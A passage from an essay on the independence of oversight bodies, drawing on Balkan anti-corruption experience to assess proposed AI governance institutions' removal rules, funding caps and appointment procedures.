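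The Balkan record partly supports using outsiders, though foreign testers would need outside scrutiny too. Priebe's foreign experts examined abuses that Macedonian oversight bodies had left alone. In Kosovo, however, accusations of corruption damaged EULEX, the EU's justice mission, as Arber Fetahu describes in a chapter published alongside Dafa's. Its own chief judge made such accusations in 2017, and the mission replied that he was himself under investigation. An earlier independent review had rejected the charge that EULEX covered up cases, but concluded that it should have been able to lay the foundations of a system that could fight corruption.

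Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a new independent body, and judge its independence by who can remove its members and who pays them. The body would publish judgements on whether AI companies and others had named people with the power to stop a dangerous project, but would not test models itself. Its five to seven members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. AI companies and large investors would pay into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20%, and the body would need two years of funding before it published its first judgement. Three of the proposal's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, an interest they disclose.

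The two questions bear directly on dependence on a patron, and Serbia's acting managers show why they matter. Under the funding rule, there must be at least five contributors, and losing one would cut the budget by at most a fifth. The rule offers less protection against capture by companies, because AI companies that disagree about many things might still all prefer a lenient judge.

The proposal is weaker on appointments. It lists the fields that members should come from and bars the companies and funds being judged from holding seats, but it does not say who would choose the first members. Balkan parties have had the most success in gaining influence through the choice of members. The removal rule could also help a faction. On a seven-member board, four allies could remove the other three one by one, while those three could never remove any of the four. Requiring five votes from the other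 six members would prevent this.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) calls for a national safety infrastructure in the UK that could determine when police may responsibly use general-purpose AI. A body with that authority could do more good than one that only publishes opinions, but ministers who wanted the police to adopt a system quickly would also have more reason to appoint leaders who would approve it.

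None of these proposals directly addresses the exchange of posts for support. A simple addition would require candidates to declare political donations, campaign work and any close relatives in jobs that the appointing minister controls. Reporters had to discover Dragan Sikimić's donation to the SNS themselves. A declaration would give selectors these facts before the appointment, though it would not reveal a private promise. A false declaration could be grounds for dismissal that any court could check.
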